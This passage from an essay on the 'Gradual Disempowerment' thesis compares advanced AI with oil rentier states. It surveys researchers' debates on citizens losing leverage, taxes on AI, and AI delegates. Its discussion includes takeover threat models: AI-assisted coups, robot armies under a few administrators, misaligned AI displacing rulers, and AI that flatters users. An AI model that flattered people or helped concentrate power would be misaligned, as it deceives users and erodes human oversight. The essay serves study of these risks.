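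These experiments support the first half of the rentier theory better than the cross-country figures do, but they measure what citizens do, not whether governments make concessions. The Congolese experiment also introduced a tax where there had been almost none. People who have voted and paid taxes all their lives might not lose interest in politics just because their taxes fell, and they might take more interest if their income came to depend on what the government decided to give them.

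### Generous governments that citizens cannot remove

The Gulf monarchies show that a government can need little from its citizens and still treat them well materially. Ross notes that oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Citizens of these countries have generally paid no income tax, and they receive free schooling, free health care and, in many cases, a secure government job. But they have little power to choose or remove the people who govern them.

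Studies of oil and democracy measure citizens' lack of political power but not their living standards. So even if the political resource curse is real, it supports only relative disempowerment, the milder of the two outcomes in Gradual Disempowerment. It provides little evidence that a state will let its citizens go hungry once it stops needing them.

Most Gulf citizens never had much influence to lose. The merchants of Kuwait and Qatar, who traditionally had some hold over their rulers, are a closer match for the AI argument. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal's finding that the discovery of oil made both governments less accountable to them.

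The Gulf's rulers may be generous to citizens because discontented citizens could still cause trouble. Kiren Aziz Chaudhry, whom Ross quotes, argued that in the 1970s Middle Eastern governments used oil revenue for programmes "explicitly designed to depoliticize the population". If AI made discontent less dangerous, the benefits would depend more on the rulers' goodwill. The Gulf's private companies need their foreign workers, but these workers receive far less than citizens do, and a government can deport those who protest.

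### Norway and other democracies

The argument about AI largely concerns countries that are already democratic, where oil seems to have done much less harm to democracy. Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of GDP in 1995, more than twice the share in Indonesia, which was then a dictatorship. But Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one. Ross observed that large discoveries did not seem to harm democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

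In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a case similar to Gradual Disempowerment's. They argue that once AI can do people's work, governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people, much as oil states have less reason to invest in their citizens. They treat Norway as an exception and credit its strong democratic institutions. Norway's example is encouraging for other established democracies, but it cannot show whether those institutions would have been enough alone, because Norway also kept depending on its citizens through the oil boom. It went on taxing them heavily, and their work still produced most of its national income.

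Research on other democracies is inconsistent. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had little effect on countries that were already democratic. Masi and Ricciuti report that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, while others find no such benefit. Lall's reanalysis, by contrast, indicates that after 1980 oil and other non-tax revenue destabilised democracies and prolonged dictatorships.

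Oil may even have helped democracy in Latin America. Blanco and colleagues describe the political scientist Thad Dunning's argument that rich elites fear democracy less when oil revenue gives the government less reason to tax their private wealth. AI would have the same effect only if its profits went to the state. If the profits went to the elite instead, voters would have good reason to tax them, and the elite would have more to fear from elections.

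### How far the comparison carries over to AI

AI could make a government less dependent on its people than oil does, because an oil state still needs people to pump the oil, run its offices and guard its ruler. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on the military. In late 1978 striking oil workers shut off most of the exports that paid for his government, and the following February the army declared itself neutral and the regime fell. Oil income had freed the Shah from relying on taxpayers, but he still needed oil workers and soldiers. A government that relied on AI for its income, administration and defence might not have to fear strikes or an army that refuses to defend it.

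In other respects AI fits the theory badly. AI profits would clearly meet only one of Beblawi's three conditions, that few people help to produce them. The customers might be mostly domestic, and the money would go first to private companies. Andersen and Ross's result suggests that who receives the money first matters a great deal, because oil did little harm to democracy while companies kept the rents. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), an early draft of their study, Haber and Menaldo note that Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal even argued that oil helps democracy when the industry is privately owned.

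But private ownership is not a reliable safeguard. Smith and Waldner describe a study of American states, where private companies own the oil and coal. States with more oil and coal wealth had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. This evidence is more relevant to AI than most research on the Gulf because it comes from a rich democracy, though a governor who wins by a wide margin can still lose the next election.

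A government could also tax private AI profits heavily, which would give it income similar to oil rents. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the government then became the main distributor of this wealth, it would gain influence over people as they lost their economic influence over it.

Citizens would not necessarily be safer if AI companies kept their profits. Before the 1970s, a government that received little of its country's oil money still had farmers, traders and wage earners to tax, but AI could leave few people with earnings worth taxing.

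## Could citizens keep their power over the state anyway?

Citizens with no earnings worth taxing could still vote for a government that promised to protect them, and their parliament would still make the law. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how the world might handle advanced AI, makes a version of this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects the people who hold formal power over the state to keep it, as long as AI does what they want.

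### Votes and empty titles

In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit asked why formal power should keep translating into real power, using the British monarchy as his example. The government still does many things in the King's name, and the tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kulveit traces it back through earlier customs organisations to about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money, but the present King has almost no such power. Voters could end up in a similar position, still electing a government that they no longer controlled.

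Another commenter replied that kings lost their power through violence or the threat of it, not through quiet drift. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied Parliament and was overthrown, and his replacement accepted tighter limits. Unpopular taxes in America led to a revolution there, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up the rest of their power peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of others, which is much closer to the sudden takeover that *Gradual Disempowerment* sets aside.

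The commenter is right about the history, so the monarchy is poor evidence that power can slip away unnoticed. But it still shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. The King can't use his formal powers against the elected government because soldiers, judges and officials would obey the government instead of him. Elections depend on the same people. If AI systems replace them, whether a defeated government can stay in office will depend on whose instructions those systems follow.

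Duvenaud partly agrees with the commenter. In an interview that the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in January 2026, he said he thought people's connection to the state would most likely weaken gradually, and that something faster, such as a coup, would follow. At present, someone who announces on the radio that he is the new president has to win over commanders and soldiers, and anyone who knows a soldier can call and check. If a few people had administrator access to a robot army, neither the public nor the rest of the government could easily tell who was in charge. Duvenaud added that the paper's point was that people could lose a similar amount of control without a coup.

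Duvenaud thinks the English aristocracy may be a better comparison than the monarchy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. No one had to remove them by force. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. This fits relative disempowerment quite well, though the aristocrats fell behind other people, who had their own reasons to want a say in government.

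Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, has a different worry about formal power. In an interview summary by Qureshi, she points out that checks and balances developed over centuries "to work at human speeds" and doubts they will automatically work at the speed of AI. For example, a court that takes a year to strike down an unlawful order gives little protection if AI systems can carry out the order in a day.

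### Would any humans still be in charge?

Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed. But he thinks power would then pass to a fairly small number of officials, business executives and owners of capital. He argues that AI would probably have to be misaligned for these people to lose power too.

Davidson reasons that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that perhaps dozens of people control them. If their AI were aligned, they could ask it where events were heading and get a truthful answer. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even when each side could gain by cheating in a single deal, because each can punish the other's cheating later. He therefore finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all let themselves be pushed aside.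 He guesses that this outcome, with alignment solved, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes his notes as very rough and offers no calculation behind the figure.

One of Kulveit's two replies was that people use "aligned" too loosely. He thinks humans could still lose power even if AI did what its developers wanted and handled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Only a far more demanding kind of alignment would rule this out, such as AI that did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

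The other was that an institution's AI would serve the institution, and the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. Kulveit asked whom the US government's AI systems would answer to. If they served the government as a whole, humans would rubber-stamp their decisions. If they served the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens would fight.

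Davidson asked in response what would make the AI loyal to the state rather than to the people running it, who could presumably foresee the problem and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that did serve the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its citizens.

Kulveit's description fits today's bureaucracies well. A tax official is supposed to follow the tax code even if a minister wants a friend's file to disappear. But ministers cannot change the consciences of thousands of officials, whereas someone has to decide the purpose of a government's AI and may be able to change that purpose later. Unless the law prevents such changes, rulers seem more likely to gain power from AI than to lose it. If the law does prevent them, Kulveit's scenario becomes more plausible, because the AI would follow rules that no single official could alter.

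Such an AI might be good for citizens, as Davidson suggests, because it could refuse an unlawful order the way a conscientious official would. But national security and economic growth are also official purposes of the state, and an AI that put them first could serve the state faithfully while giving citizens very little of what they wanted.

Davidson also tried to build a convincing story in which everyone loses power. It has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. The leaders are too numerous and too suspicious of one another to cooperate. A government would need to inspect all the data and code used to train another country's AI to check that it would keep an agreement, and the other country would refuse for fear of giving away an advantage. The leaders also expect to survive, so they have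 less reason to stop the loss of power. Davidson found the story more convincing than he expected but still unlikely, partly because he thinks fewer people would hold power than it assumes.

This dispute is mostly about whether officials and owners keep control or lose it to AI. In either case, most citizens have already lost their leverage over the state, and Davidson agrees that this is a real risk. The outcome might still matter to citizens, because human rulers need food, clean air and a habitable climate, and so have reasons to protect some of what everyone else needs. But they have no comparable reason to protect free speech or fair trials for people who cannot threaten them.

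### Living on payments from the state

Citizens could instead use their remaining influence to claim a share of AI's wealth. Davidson thinks governments could easily tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Kulveit and colleagues also propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, to support people and to subsidise human work in important sectors.

Gradual Disempowerment warns that supporting people through government payments produces a "shifted burden". When people lose their wages, the state has to provide for them, so they come to depend on it just when it needs them less. The payments solve the economic problem but give the state leverage over the people who receive them. A worker who annoys one employer can look for another, but a person who lives on government payments depends for income on the state alone, which also runs the police.

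Subsidised jobs would give citizens less power than they seem to. An ordinary strike costs the employer money, but if the government was paying people to do work that AI could do more cheaply, a strike might save it the subsidy. Jobs that give people real control over something, such as sitting on a jury or authorising the use of force, would be an exception.

Kulveit argued that investments would not free people from this dependence, because owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, when property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud's interview with 80,000 Hours contains a good answer. Someone who loses their savings today can usually rebuild them by working. If nobody would pay for their labour, the same loss might be permanent, so a government that threatened to take their property would have much more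 power over them.

Duvenaud also expects politics to become more bitter. If people's only income is a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), their main way to get richer is to persuade the government to pay their group more. Many citizens might become something like full-time activists. A government under constant pressure from them would have a reason to weaken their influence.

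Gradual Disempowerment says rentier states show that people take less part in politics when they pay no tax, but Duvenaud expects them to take more part. Both could happen in different places, since people who feel sure of their payments from the state may lose interest in politics, while people who have to compete for payments may organise. But if Duvenaud is right, governments would have to push citizens out of politics, which citizens would be more likely to notice than their own gradual withdrawal.

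Living on state payments does not by itself make people powerless. Pensioners in many rich democracies get much of their income from the state, and politicians court them because they vote. Their countries still need other people's work and taxes, which AI could change, but pensioners' influence comes largely from elections. If AI makes states less dependent on citizens' work and taxes, the danger therefore depends heavily on whether elections can still remove a government.

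Davidson suggests making citizens less dependent on the state by using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital. The law would require people to invest it and let them spend only the returns. They would then have an income that the government didn't have to approve every year. At a return of 4 per cent, an income of $20,000 a year would require $500,000 per person. That is $5 trillion for a country with 10 million adults, so few governments could do it before AI had made their economies much larger.

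A government could still confiscate the money, but taking property from millions of people is more visible than failing to raise a benefit in line with prices, and easier to challenge in court. Davidson's plan would therefore make citizens safer as long as courts could still overrule the government. People would also need to be able to invest in the companies that were growing. Duvenaud pointed out that Anthropic and xAI were privately held when he gave the interview, so the average person could not buy shares in them directly, although nobody had planned to exclude the public from such a large source of new wealth.

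Timing matters as much as design. In 2026, supporters of a token tax argued for passing one before citizens lose their leverage. The tax would charge for AI use by the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. While their work and taxes still matter, citizens can demand the tax and punish politicians who refuse, but in twenty years they might have no way to pressure politicians into passing it.

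But passing a tax early does not ensure that a later government will keep it or spend the proceeds on citizens. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites extended the vote, elites could similarly break promises of money once the threat of revolt had passed. A token tax would be more secure if it paid for assets that citizens owned, or if a constitution protected it. However, the tax would give the government a financial reason to replace workers faster, because revenue would rise with AI use.

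Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it. And if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least power. This problem applies more to bans on using AI than to taxes on it, since a taxed AI industry can still grow quickly. But companies could move to countries with lower taxes, so a high tax would probably need international agreement.

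### Noticing the problem and responding

Davidson thinks one reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment is that it would be slow. People might not see an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup coming until it was too late to stop it. With gradual disempowerment, they would have years to see what was going wrong, and they could use powerful AI to help fix it. He concludes that most work on the problem can wait.

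This assumes that people will recognise the problem while they can still do something about it. In relative disempowerment, people live well, so voters have little reason to complain while their votes still count. Davidson observes that if everyone were absolutely disempowered, they would have an enormous incentive to solve the problem. By then, however, they would have very little power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies that profit from replacing people would meanwhile spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

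Gradual Disempowerment proposes watching for early signs that citizens are losing power, including how complicated legislation has become, how much courts, policymakers and security forces use AI, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do. The last would be the most useful and is probably the hardest to measure. A government can hold every election on time, and even change hands, while following much the same advice from the same AI systems. That wouldn't prove voters had lost influence, though, because they might agree with the advice.

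Lionel Page, the economist who described the cost of the Stasi's surveillance, argued in October 2026 that AI could also help citizens keep politicians in check. An assistant that read every bill, budget and voting record could tell a voter which promises a politician had broken, which now takes a newspaper or a lobby group.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would faithfully represent a person's interests and keep up with negotiations between other AI systems. Davidson similarly thinks many problems with overseeing government could be fixed if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests.

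Delegates could restore some leverage by making it easier for people to act together. In the earlier example, the government gets only 10 per cent of its revenue from citizens, and the concession would cost it 5 per cent. A tax strike by a quarter of citizens fails because it costs the government only 2.5 per cent. If their delegates organised 60 per cent of them, the strike would cost 6 per cent, and the concession would be cheaper. But once citizens supply less than 5 per cent of revenue, even a strike that everyone joins costs the government less than the concession.

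In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud called AI advice that is truly on people's side the biggest reason for hope, but he had doubts about it. One was that good advice to each person doesn't make others cooperate, so people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they may have done before the First World War.

Duvenaud also thinks governments are unlikely to tolerate AI systems that organise well against them. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not help people build bombs, but it is harder to say whether it should help them organise a very effective protest against a government they have good reason to dislike. A government might keep AI that does whatever it asks and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions".

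Stopping citizens from using AI to organise would be easiest in countries that already restrict protest and the internet. In democracies, courts and rights of assembly would make an open ban difficult, though a broad rule against helping with unrest could have much the same effect. People can also download some AI models and run them on their own computers, which a government would struggle to control. Those models may be weaker than the government's, but citizens may not need the best AI to organise a tax strike or compare voting records.

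Companies could also weaken civilian AI without a government order. In Davidson's pessimistic story, they stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer to hear that they and their political side are right. Davidson doubits the market would go this far, since AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to politics. Flattery is still a serious problem for delegates, because a person may not be able to tell whether a delegate is representing them faithfully or just agreeing with them.

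People would also have to trust delegates enough to let them make agreements. Douglas has since written in online comments that one of the key challenges in helping people cooperate is giving them compelling reasons to trust AI in limited roles, such as neutral arbitrator. He considers democratic oversight a larger and more complicated challenge, but says he really does not want to give up on it. He would accept a brief "pseudo-dictatorship" if the alternative were catastrophe, but would also accept a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe to avoid it.

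Douglas is less willing than Davidson to wait. He is more optimistic about getting ahead of problems than about reacting to them, because much of the work must be done in sequence and some of it is already late. A few months after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, his *Gradual Disempowerment Concrete Research Projects* listed work he hoped others would take up. He expected a bright and motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, which suggests that hardly anyone had started on them yet.
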